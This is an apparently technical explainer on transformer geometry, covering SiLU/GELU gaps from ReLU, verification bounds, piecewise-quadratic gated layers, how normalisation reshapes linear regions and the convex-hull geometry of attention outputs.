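The proof applies to exact real numbers and does not give the size of the difference from ReLU. On a computer that stores activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ rounds to $z$ for every stored $z$ of 6 or more. It is therefore more useful to ask how large the difference gets and how often a neuron's input falls in the range where it is large.

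### The size of the gap

Write $\rho$ for the smooth activation and $e(z) = \max(0,z) - \rho(z)$ for its gap to ReLU. The gap is

$$e_{\mathrm{GELU}}(z) = |z|\,\Phi(-|z|), \qquad e_{\mathrm{SiLU}}(z) = \frac{|z|}{1+e^{|z|}}.$$

The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - f(z)$, where $f$ is GELU or SiLU, is never negative and is the same at $z$ and $-z$. For GELU, the symmetry follows from the identity $\mathrm{GELU}(-z) = \mathrm{GELU}(z) - z$, which appears in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026).

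| $\lvert z\rvert$ | GELU gap | SiLU gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.033 |
| 10 | below $10^{-20}$ | 0.0005 |

GELU's gap from ReLU peaks at about 0.170, near $|z|=0.75$, and SiLU's at about 0.278, near $|z|=1.28$. Both then fall quickly. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* also shows that GELU's gap at a positive $z$ is at most the normal density $\varphi(z)$. SiLU's gap is below $|z|e^{-|z|}$ and decays much more slowly, so "far from the boundary" means $|z|$ of roughly 3 for GELU and 6 or 7 for SiLU.

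For a layer $y = M\rho(Wx+b)+c$, replacing $\rho$ with ReLU changes output $i$ by $\sum_k M_{ik}\,e(z_k)$. Every gap lies between 0 and the maximum $\delta$ (0.170 or 0.278), so

$$-\delta \sum_{M_{ik}<0} |M_{ik}| \;\le\; y_i^{\mathrm{ReLU}} - y_i \;\le\; \delta \sum_{M_{ik}>0} M_{ik}.$$

The first output of the three-neuron network has weights 1 and $-2$, so the change must lie between $-0.557$ and $0.278$. At $(0.2, 0.3)$ it is $-0.288$.

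The bound doesn't depend on the size of the pre-activations, but the outputs grow with them. Multiplying all three pre-activations by ten at that same input gives $(2, 3)$ with ReLU and $(1.83, 2.89)$ with SiLU. This reduces the error in the first output from more than the output's own size to less than a tenth of it.

In a wide layer, the worst-case bound is very pessimistic. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has 3,072 GELU neurons, as in GPT-2 small, and that half of their output weights are $+0.02$ and half are $-0.02$. The bound allows a change of 5.2. If every neuron were at the maximum gap and the signs were random, the change would typically be about 0.19, because most of the errors cancel. Stacking layers weakens the guarantee further, since each layer can amplify the error it receives.

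### What measurements of real models add

Applying the bound to a trained model requires knowing how many pre-activations lie close to zero. Published measurements are related to this number but don't provide it. *Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots the inputs to SiLU in several layers of LLaMA-2 and finds that about 70% are negative. It treats those neurons as nearly off. But SiLU's gap from ReLU is largest at $-1.28$, so the share of inputs below zero does not determine the share in the curved zone. For example, if pre-activations were normally distributed with 70% below zero, 99% would lie within 3 of zero at a standard deviation of 1, but only 21% at a standard deviation of 10.

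The distribution of pre-activations measured in one model also can't be assumed to hold in another. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that the distributions in the Llama and Falcon language models differ a lot. It also describes OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch with four activations ranging from SiLU to ReLU. Their pre-activations had the same distribution at the start of training, but the distributions then diverged, with pre-activations more concentrated around zero in models whose activation was closer to ReLU.

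A more direct test is to remove the difference between the smooth activation and a piecewise-linear one in a working model and measure the effect. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) did this only for negative pre-activations, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They set these to zero before the SiLU, as ReLU would, in "Wasserstein neurons", the ones whose pre-activations are distributed least like a bell curve. Changing 2% of the neurons in each layer this way doubled perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in Llama and Mistral, and changing 5% doubled it in Qwen. The same change to random neurons did far less damage. To do as much damage as with the top 1%, they had to change about 35% of the least unusual neurons in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

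The damage was mostly to grammar. On a benchmark where the model must pick the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones, and guessing scores 50%, Llama's score fell from 84.4% to 55.2% when 1% of its neurons were treated. Treating a random 1% instead lowered it only to 84.1%.

Kong and colleagues also tried the other half of the swap, using ReLU for positive pre-activations and SiLU for negative ones. This changed very little, even though the gap between SiLU and ReLU is the same size at x and −x. One likely reason is that for positive pre-activations the gap is a correction to a larger number, whereas for negative ones it is the neuron's entire output. In Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, they found a neuron that separates the words "for" and "the", whose input vectors are similar. In eight of the ten token pairs that this neuron separates most strongly, both pre-activations are negative,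 but one is more negative than the other. GELU maps the more negative one almost to zero and the other to a visibly negative value, while ReLU would map both to zero.

The error constants are small, but a sign pattern discards information that these models use, and losing it in a few neurons substantially hurts their performance. A model trained with ReLU would learn to handle grammar differently, so the experiment does not show that grammar requires a smooth activation.

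### Two substitutes for a region

Inside a linear region the Jacobian is constant. With a smooth activation we can ask for a Jacobian that is nearly constant. Fix an input $x_0$ and a tolerance $\tau$, and take the connected set around $x_0$ on which

$$\|J(x) - J(x_0)\| \le \tau.$$

This turns the forum reader's suggestion of comparing derivatives into a definition, and it comes with a guarantee. If the straight line from $x_0$ to $x$ stays in the set, then integrating the Jacobian along it gives

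$$\big\| f(x) - f(x_0) - J(x_0)(x - x_0) \big\| \le \tau\,\|x-x_0\|.$$

For one hidden layer, the Jacobian depends on $x$ only through the neurons' slopes $\rho'(z_k)$, so it stays close to its value at $x_0$ if every slope does. A SiLU neuron with pre-activation 5 has slope 1.03, and its slope stays within 0.1 of that for every $z$ above about 1.0. For a tolerance of 0.05, $z$ must stay above about 3.3. A neuron at $z=0$ has slope 0.5, which changes by 0.1 when $z$ moves by about 0.2.

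Each neuron restricts the input to a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, or to one side of a single hyperplane. These constraints intersect in a convex polyhedron, as in the ReLU case. If every slope changes by at most $\tau$, the Jacobian changes by at most $\tau\|M\|\|W\|$. For ReLU neurons and any $\tau$ below 1, the construction gives the ordinary linear region.

Unlike linear regions, tolerance regions do not tile the input space. Each input has its own region and neighbouring regions overlap, so there is no finite list of regions to count or to use as a code.

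Researchers can approximate the activation more closely by using more than two linear pieces. One method splits an interval into pieces of length $s$ and joins the points on the curve at the ends of each piece with a straight line. The error is then at most $Ks^2/8$, where $K$ is the largest second derivative in absolute value: 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.80 for GELU, both at $z=0$. For SiLU between $-8$ and $8$, $m$ equal pieces give an error of at most $16/m^2$. The actual maximum error is 0.054 with 16 pieces and 0.015 with 32. Outside that interval, ReLU's two pieces are within 0.003 of SiLU.

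The slopes converge more slowly than the outputs. Their error is at most $Ks/2$, a bound that halves when the number of pieces doubles, from 0.23 with 16 pieces to 0.12 with 32. Accurate Jacobians therefore require many more pieces than accurate outputs. Each neuron also contributes $m-1$ parallel boundaries instead of one, and its entry in the sign pattern has $m$ possible values.

### Linear bounds that hold with certainty

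Formal verification makes a stricter use of linear pieces. A verifier tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a small neighbourhood, for example for every slight change to the vectors that represent a sentence. Approximate agreement is no use for this, so the verifier encloses each activation between two straight lines:

$$\underline{a}\,z + \underline{b} \;\le\; \rho(z) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,z + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for all } z \in [l,u].$$

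It then substitutes these bounds layer by layer to get affine bounds on the output in terms of the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) bounds every neuron of a transformer this way.

For $z$ between $-1$ and 1, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ lies between $0.5z$ and $0.5z+0.231$. ReLU's band on the same interval is wider, from $0.5z$ to $0.5z+0.5$. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the interval and treats each part separately. Splitting at zero reduces the width of ReLU's band to zero, since ReLU is linear on each side, and the width of SiLU's to 0.054. By the square law, halving the interval cuts SiLU's error to about a quarter, so repeated splitting shrinks the error but never eliminates it.

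*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier based on this difference. It splits smooth activations at points other than zero, chosen in advance to minimise the area between the upper and lower bounding lines. On one network with sine activations, the share of cases it could verify rose from 4% to 60%. The paper also applies the verifier to networks with GELU and to small vision transformers.

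Some bounds hold without restricting the input to an interval. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) bounds the activation separately for positive and negative inputs, and these bounds are exact for ReLU. For positive inputs, SiLU's gate is between ½ and 1, so $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ lies between $z/2$ and $z$. For negative inputs, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ lies between $-0.279$ and 0.

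Products need planes in place of lines. If $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$, then

$$qk \le k_U q + q_L k - q_L k_U \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \le k_L q + q_U k - q_U k_L.$$

Each plane touches the surface along two edges of the rectangle and can be wrong by the rectangle's full area, $(q_U-q_L)(k_U-k_L)$, at one corner. Taking the smaller of the two planes at each point reduces the maximum error to a quarter of that, but the result is no longer a plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) expresses this minimum with a ReLU and then applies the existing linear bounds for ReLU. On 1,400 verification tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, this gave tighter results than the 2020 method in most cases. The products in the paper come from attention, and its models use plain ReLU in their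 feed-forward layers, but the inequalities hold for any product, including the one in a gated layer.

### Gated layers are piecewise quadratic

*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated layer in modern language models, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A hidden unit in a SwiGLU layer computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot u)\,(p\cdot u)$, and replacing SiLU with ReLU changes it by $e(g\cdot u)\,|p\cdot u|$. Because this error scales with $|p\cdot u|$, no constant such as the 0.278 above bounds it.

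With a hard gate only the product remains, and the simplest such unit is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\,x_2.$$

Its boundary is the vertical axis. To the right of it, $f$ equals $x_1x_2$ and the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which differs at every point. Crossing the boundary at height $x_2$ changes the gradient by $(x_2, 0)$, so the size of the change varies along the boundary and is zero at the origin. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the change is the same everywhere along a boundary.

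A whole layer with hard gates has the same structure. Let $s_j$ be 1 if $g_j\cdot u>0$ and 0 otherwise, and let $M_{kj}$ be the output weights. Output $k$ is

$$y_k = u^\top \Big(\sum_j s_j\, M_{kj}\, g_j\, p_j^\top\Big)\, u.$$

Only the gate vectors $g_j$ determine the regions. Within a region the sign pattern is fixed, and each output is a quadratic form in the input. A ReLU region can be described by one matrix and one offset for all its outputs, but these regions need a separate matrix for each output. For vectors of length 2,048, as in LLaMA-3.2-1B, that is 2,048 matrices of size $2{,}048\times 2{,}048$ per region.

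Composing gated layers can also curve the boundaries between regions. If a later layer's gate has pre-activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\,x_2 - \tfrac14$, its boundary in the input plane is the hyperbola $x_1x_2=\tfrac14$, and the region on the origin's side is not convex. The polynomial degree stays at one in a ReLU network, but each gated layer can double it, so ten layers can reach degree 1,024 even without attention or normalisation.

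The quadratic growth is visible in trained models. Many language models develop massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these in Llama 2 7B to one or two early feed-forward layers. For the affected tokens, the researchers found that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged, so each output is close to a single quadratic form. In the extreme coordinates, one eigenvalue dominates the form, so the output is roughly a constant times $(v\cdot u)^2$ for a fixed direction $v$.

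Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found it approximately true in only one. Without using that assumption, they prove that if one input coordinate grows to a large value $t$ while the others stay fixed, the output approaches $t^2 y^*$, where $y^*$ combines only the hidden units whose gate weight for that coordinate is positive. In that limit the soft gates become hard, and the layer acts as the quadratic map of one region.

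In LLaMA-3.2-1B they traced the extreme outputs to one coordinate of the layer's input. In one example, that coordinate was 8.8 for the first token of the text, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value, and the layer's output reached values of around 400. They also fed the layer random vectors. Extreme outputs appeared when the largest entry was in that coordinate, but not when it was in either of the two others they tried.

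### Is an affine spline exact for Llama's feed-forward layer?

Balestriero and colleagues build their analysis of Llama 2 and Mistral on the formula

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} (A_\omega x + b_\omega)\,\mathbf{1}_{\{x\in\omega\}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of regions and the last factor is 1 if $x$ lies in region $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that the activation in these models is smooth. Their answer is that it is a ReLU with probabilistic region membership, by the 2018 result of Balestriero and Baraniuk, and they conclude that the formula is "an exact formulation of the MLP as used in LLMs".

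The conclusion does not follow, even for a layer without the second projection. Replacing the ones and zeros with probabilities reproduces the output of a SiLU neuron exactly. But the probabilities vary with $x$, and the resulting function is analytic, so it is not affine on any open set and is not an affine spline. The formula as printed is an affine spline, but it is not exact.

Omitting the second projection is more serious, because no treatment of the gate can fix it. The paper's argument covers SiLU but leaves out the factor $p\cdot u$. Terminology may have contributed, since the 2018 paper calls SiLU itself the "sigmoid gated linear unit", a name that also fits Llama's layer with its two projections. Even with a hard gate, the layer is not affine within a region. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ equals 1, 4 and 9 at $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$. These points are in one region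 and equally spaced on a line, so an affine map would give equally spaced outputs.

A finer partition can't make the spline exact either. A piecewise-affine function with finitely many pieces grows at most in proportion to its input, while the theorem of Mao and colleagues shows that the layer grows with the square of its input. In a real model, the normalisation before the layer keeps its inputs bounded, so a spline with enough pieces can come as close as one likes, though this takes many pieces. On a square with side $s$, the best affine fit to $x_1x_2$ is off by up to $s^2/4$. Cutting the unit square into 100 smaller squares therefore reduces the error by a factor of 100. For a curve in one variable, 100 pieces reduce it by a factor of about 10,000.

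The soft region assignment does extend to gated layers if the pieces are allowed to be quadratic. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$, each unit satisfies

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot u)\,(p\cdot u) = \sigma(g\cdot u)\,\big[(g\cdot u)(p\cdot u)\big] + \big(1-\sigma(g\cdot u)\big)\cdot 0,$$

an exact weighted average of a quadratic map and zero. Summing over the units makes the whole layer an average of quadratic maps, one for each sign pattern of the gates.

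Much of what Balestriero and colleagues compute does not depend on the disputed formula. Their published code takes only the gate projection, records which entries are positive, and divides the entries' absolute values by the lengths of the gate vectors to get distances to the boundaries. It never computes the matrices $A_\omega$, which do not exist for a Llama layer. The boundaries are hyperplanes that exist whether the map between them is affine, quadratic or smooth.

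## What does layer normalisation do to the regions?

A feed-forward layer's neurons switch at hyperplanes in its input space, and in a transformer the inputs have already been normalised. Interpretability researchers mostly study the vector before normalisation, which they call the residual stream because residual connections make it a running sum of everything the earlier blocks have added. A region of the residual stream is the set of vectors that normalisation sends into one region of the feed-forward layer, and its shape depends on whether that feed-forward layer has biases.

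### Every direction becomes one point

If we leave out $\epsilon$ for the moment, RMSNorm divides $x$ by $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that, before the gain $\gamma$ is applied, this normalisation moves $x$ to the nearest point on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. It sends every positive multiple of $x$ to the same point, and $-x$ to the opposite point.

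*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) showed that subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along $\mathbf 1 = (1, \dots, 1)$. This puts the vector in a hyperplane through the origin, and dividing by the standard deviation then puts it on a sphere inside that hyperplane. So LayerNorm gives $x$ and $kx + c\mathbf 1$ the same output for any positive $k$ and any $c$. In two dimensions, it has two possible outputs, apart from the degenerate case where both entries are equal.

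The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid unless all the gain's entries have the same absolute value, and LayerNorm's shift $\beta$ moves the ellipsoid off the origin. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) places the outputs exactly on this ellipsoid. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, keeps $\epsilon$ and finds that the outputs lie slightly inside it. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a vector of length 12 reaches 99.99% of the full radius, but one of length 0.2 reaches only 70%.

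Most vectors in a trained model are long enough that this doesn't matter. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models. The average length of a residual vector was 12 in Llama-3-8B and 44 in Llama-2-7B, and the longest in Llama-2-7B was 3,288. After the normalisation that precedes Llama-2-7B's feed-forward layers, the average was 17 and the longest was 31.

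### Without biases, the regions are cones

Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, which has no shift, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and their feed-forward layers have no biases. The gate of neuron $k$ therefore has the pre-activation

$$z_k = \frac{g_k \cdot (\gamma \odot x)}{r(x)} = \frac{(\gamma \odot g_k)\cdot x}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\|x\|^2 + \epsilon}.$$

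Since $r(x)$ is always positive, $z_k$ has the same sign as $(\gamma \odot g_k)\cdot x$. The boundary is therefore exactly a hyperplane through the origin, even with $\epsilon$ included. If $x$ satisfies the inequalities for a sign pattern, so does every positive multiple of $x$, so each region is a convex cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin. *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) proves that ReLU networks of any depth have conic regions if all their biases are zero.

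In the three-neuron example, removing the bias of $-1$ from the third neuron makes all three switching lines pass through the origin. They cut the plane into six wedges instead of seven regions, and the triangle disappears. The patterns also come in opposite pairs, since $-x$ reverses every sign. In general, $n_1$ hyperplanes through the origin of an $n_0$-dimensional space make at most

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{n_0-1}\binom{n_1-1}{j}$$

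cones. To see why, take a slice parallel to one of the hyperplanes, a little way from the origin. It meets exactly half of the cones, and the other $n_1 - 1$ hyperplanes cut it in the ordinary way.

The map on a cone is still not affine, because of the division by the norm. With ReLU in place of the gated activation, the output within a cone would be $MDW\Gamma x / r(x)$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. Ignoring $\epsilon$, this depends only on the direction of $x$, and its Jacobian is

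$$J = \frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\, M D W \Gamma \left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

The last factor removes any part of a step that points along $x$, and the first shrinks the effect of the rest as $x$ gets longer. A step of length 1 perpendicular to $x$ turns a vector of length 12 by almost 5°, but one of length 3,288 by only about 0.02°. In a hard-gated SwiGLU layer, each output is a quadratic form divided by $r(x)^2$, so it also depends only on the direction of $x$.

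Layer normalisation is nonlinear enough to serve as a network's activation function. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* points out that it bends straight lines even though it preserves directions, and that a network using it this way can learn to classify handwritten digits. Researchers often avoid the nonlinearity by holding $r(x)$ fixed at its computed value, which makes the step linear.

### Biases turn flat boundaries into circular cones

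The biases in GPT-2's feed-forward layers combine with the shift in its LayerNorm. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes the standard way to fold the gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ into the next layer. Neuron $k$ then has an effective weight vector $\hat w_k$, equal to $\gamma \odot w_k$ with its mean subtracted, and an effective bias $\hat b_k = b_k + w_k\cdot\beta$. The shift can therefore give a neuron a bias even if $b_k$ is zero.

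Let $\tilde x$ be the residual vector with its mean subtracted, and let $\theta_k$ be its angle to $\hat w_k$. Without $\epsilon$, the normalised vector has length $\sqrt d$, so

$$z_k = \sqrt d\,\|\hat w_k\|\cos\theta_k + \hat b_k,$$

and the neuron is on exactly when

$$\cos\theta_k > \tau_k, \qquad \tau_k = -\frac{\hat b_k}{\sqrt d\,\|\hat w_k\|}.$$

The boundary consists of all vectors $\tilde x$ at one fixed angle to $\hat w_k$. This is a circular cone, which is flat only if the effective bias is zero, making the angle 90°. If the bias is negative, the neuron is on inside a cone narrower than a half-space, which is convex. If the bias is positive, the neuron is off inside such a cone, and the set where it is on is not convex. The neuron is never on if $\tau_k$ is above 1 and always on if $\tau_k$ is below $-1$.

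A two-dimensional example shows this, using RMSNorm with a gain of 1. Let a neuron have weights $(1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$ and bias $b$, so that $z = \cos\theta + b$, where $\theta$ is the input's angle to the horizontal axis. The neuron is on within 60° of the axis when $b = -0.5$, a wedge of 120°, and within 120° when $b = +0.5$, a wedge of 240°. The larger wedge is not convex, because it contains the inputs $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$ but not their midpoint, $(-1, 0)$. Without normalisation, a single neuron is always on in a half-plane, which is convex.

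In high dimensions, a small threshold has a large effect, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a threshold of $\tau = 0.1$ corresponds to an angle of 84°, yet only about 0.3% of random directions pass it. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1,253 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons are "universal", meaning that their activity closely matches that of some neuron in models trained from other random starting points. These neurons usually have clear interpretations and large negative biases, and are seldom active. Each responds only within a narrow cone around its weight vector.

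### A proof that normalisation changes nothing

In Appendix A.1 of their toxicity paper, Balestriero and colleagues compare $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ with $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)) + x$, where MLP is the feed-forward layer. They state that the number of regions, whether two inputs share a region, and which region an input lies in are the same for both. The added $x$ makes no difference because it is added after the neurons have switched on or off. They don't derive the result for the normalisation in the appendix, but they explain in a figure caption that without biases the regions are cones, so $x$ and $x/\|x\|$ lie in the same one.

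With a bias, all three claims can fail. If RMSNorm with a gain of 1 is placed before the original three-neuron network, every input lands on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. The circle misses the triangle, since no point of the triangle is more than 1 from the origin, so the number of regions falls from seven to six. The inputs $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.8, 1.2)$ were in different regions, but now both land on the same point, and the pattern for $(0.2, 0.3)$ changes from 110 to 111.

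Zero biases are not quite enough either, because the caption's argument leaves out the gain. $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ switches neuron $k$ where $g_k\cdot x = 0$, but the normalised version switches it where $(\gamma\odot g_k)\cdot x = 0$. For $g = (1, -1)$, $\gamma = (2, 1)$ and $x = (1, 1.5)$, the first expression is $-0.5$ and the second is $+0.5$. If no gain is zero, both versions have the same number of cones, because rescaling the axes maps the cones of one version one to one onto those of the other.

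RMSNorm changes a vector's direction only through its gain, and Gupta and colleagues found that the normalisation before the feed-forward layer turns vectors by 23.5° on average in Llama-2-7B and 24.6° in Llama-3-8B. A randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/180°$. If the gate vectors pointed in random directions, ignoring the gain would therefore give the wrong sign for about 13% of neurons, or about 1,400 of the 11,008 in a Llama-2-7B layer.

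LayerNorm's mean subtraction causes a further mismatch because it removes a dimension and can merge regions. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) proves that the subtraction also lowers a Bayesian measure of the next layer's complexity by half a unit per neuron, while RMSNorm leaves the measure unchanged. But the subtraction usually moves vectors very little. In six of the seven models that Gupta and colleagues measured, residual vectors were already within 1.3° of perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$ on average. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the average angle to $\mathbf 1$ was 101°.

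| Architecture | Number of regions | Region of a given input |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm with equal positive gains, no biases | same | same |
| RMSNorm with learned gains, no biases (Llama, Mistral, Qwen) | same | same only if the weights include the gain |
| LayerNorm with no gain, shift or biases (OLMo) | can change | same only if the weights are mean-centred |
| LayerNorm with shift and biases (GPT-2) | can change | can change |

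The appendix is therefore correct for Llama and Mistral, the architectures the paper studies, if the gain is treated as part of the weights. The published code already accounts for the gain, because it runs inside the feed-forward layer on vectors that include it. Balestriero and colleagues warn that normalisation and biases in other models "may slightly affect our derivations". This understates the effect in GPT-2, where every neuron with a nonzero effective bias gets a curved boundary.

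### Does normalisation make directions monosemantic?

On the forum where Black and colleagues' work appeared, a reader asked how polytopes could have stable meanings if a transformer rescales every vector before using it. The scaling factor depends on all the features present, so a model would have little control over which polytope a feature ended up in. The reader expected training to favour meaningful directions instead. The team replied that polytopes are essentially directions if every boundary passes through the origin, but that each layer is still nonlinear. They also said they had not thought much about normalisation.

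A later post on the forum argued that LayerNorm makes every direction "monosemantic" for a single feed-forward layer, in the narrow sense that the layer applies the same affine map to all vectors along that direction. This is because normalisation sends them all to one point. The argument works with or without biases, and for one layer it removes Black and colleagues' worry that scaling a vector might change its meaning. The post also warned that models without LayerNorm could be harder to interpret, since scaling would matter again. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) has since produced versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

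The argument does not establish monosemanticity in the usual sense of standing for a single concept. Even a random direction in an untrained network is monosemantic by the post's definition.

The restriction to a single layer also matters because the residual connection adds the layer's output to the unnormalised vector. In the three-neuron network with RMSNorm, the inputs $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.8, 1.2)$ both produce the output $(-1.14, 0.22)$. Adding the inputs back gives $(-0.94, 0.52)$ and $(-0.34, 1.42)$, which point in different directions. A second layer identical to the first would put them in different regions, 010 and 011. So a vector's length can affect the computation from the next layer onwards.

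The author agreed with one reader's objection that the argument covers only a residual vector made up of a single feature. A real residual vector is a sum of many features, and adding the others could push it into another region.

Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ turns the vector towards $v$ as $\alpha$ grows. Without biases, each neuron switches at most once as the vector turns, but with biases it can switch twice. For example, if $x = (1, -3)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the neuron with the 120° wedge is off at $\alpha = 0$, on at $\alpha = 3$ and off again at $\alpha = 6$. Without normalisation it would stay on, because $v$ is perpendicular to its weights.

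The reader also wondered whether the other features might act as random noise that mostly cancels out. To test this, the author proposed gradually rotating a normalised vector towards another direction and measuring how smoothly the feed-forward layer's output changes. Smooth changes would suggest that interpretability researchers can ignore the regions.

If the gate vectors were random, each degree of rotation would switch about 61 of the 11,008 neurons in each layer of Llama-2-7B. Because a ReLU is continuous, the output would only bend slightly at each boundary. The useful quantity is therefore how much the slope changes over a given angle.

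### Experiments that turn residual vectors

Two later experiments come close to the proposed test, but both measure the effect of many layers together. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the vector after the first layer in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. For unrelated prompts, the final output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had different signs at the two ends of the line. This count is a lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed, because it leaves out the other layers and any gate that switched back.

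The visible jumps are much rarer than region boundaries, which suggests that a single boundary usually matters little. But moving along a straight line between two vectors also changes the vector's length. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either, although Janiak and colleagues expected most such lines to stay close to a sphere.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the vector while keeping its length fixed, as the forum post had proposed. They tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold. Small rotations had little effect in any direction. To find directions likely to represent a concept, they averaged the differences between paired prompts such as "He ran home" and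 "She ran home".

They then rotated towards mixtures of two such directions. In their fitted model, the response depends on $w_1|c_1|^p + w_2|c_2|^p$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the components of the change along the two directions. At $p = 2$, no particular pair of directions is special. Random directions gave $p$ of about 2, while concept directions gave about 2.3, so a mixture of concept directions has less effect than a single one. The difference is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, $p = 2.3$ makes the sine of the threshold angle about 5% larger for an equal mixture than for either direction alone.

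Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put as many layers as possible between the rotation and the measurement because the flat stretches become more pronounced with distance. The flatness could therefore come from attention or from the combined effect of many layers, so it does not show how smoothly a single feed-forward layer responds.

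## What geometry does softmax attention have?

Softmax attention has no linear regions or sharp boundaries, but there are exact theorems about attention. Balestriero and colleagues worked out where a token's attention output can lie for any attention weights. Their result holds for models in everyday use but ignores how those models compute the weights. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) includes that computation and proves that attention is piecewise cubic, but only for a different model in which ReLU replaces softmax.

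### A head's output is a weighted average

To update token $i$, head $h$ averages the projected tokens $O_h V_h u_j$ for $j \le i$, using the softmax weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, such as a segment for two points or a triangle for three points that are not on one line. The head's output therefore lies in the convex hull of its projected tokens, which Balestriero and colleagues state as a lemma. In the earlier example with single-number tokens 0 and $t$, the hull is the segment from 0 to $t$, and the output $t/(1+e^{-t^2})$ lies on it.

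The lemma still holds when the model uses normalisation, because the points are computed from vectors that have already been normalised. It also implies that a head's output is never longer than the longest of its points. But the proof doesn't use the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights, so the lemma holds equally for a trained head and for one with random queries and keys.

### Two triangles make a hexagon

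A block adds up the outputs of its heads. If one head's output can be anywhere in a set $A$ and another's anywhere in a set $B$, their sum lies in the Minkowski sum

$$A + B = \{a + b : a \in A,\ b \in B\}.$$

So the output of a whole attention layer lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' convex hulls.

Take three tokens in the plane, $u_1 = (0,0)$, $u_2 = (2,0)$ and $u_3 = (0,2)$, and leave out normalisation. Let head 1 use each vector as it is, and let head 2 multiply it by $-\tfrac12$. Head 1's hull is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Head 2's hull is a smaller triangle pointing the other way, with corners $(0,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. If each head puts all its weight on one token, there are nine possible sums:

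| | Head 2 on token 1 | Head 2 on token 2 | Head 2 on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 on token 1 | $(0,0)$ | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,-1)$ |
| Head 1 on token 2 | $(2,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(2,-1)$ |
| Head 1 on token 3 | $(0,2)$ | $(-1,2)$ | $(0,1)$ |

In this example, the six sums off the diagonal, where the two heads select different tokens, are the corners of a hexagon. The three sums where they select the same token lie inside it. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so the third token's output can be anywhere in the hexagon's interior but never on its edge. With weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, head 1 outputs $(1, 0.6)$. With weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, head 2 outputs $(-0.1, -0.3)$, and the layer's output is the sum, $(0.9, 0.3)$. In four or more dimensions, the two triangles can lie in independent planes, and then all nine sums are corners.

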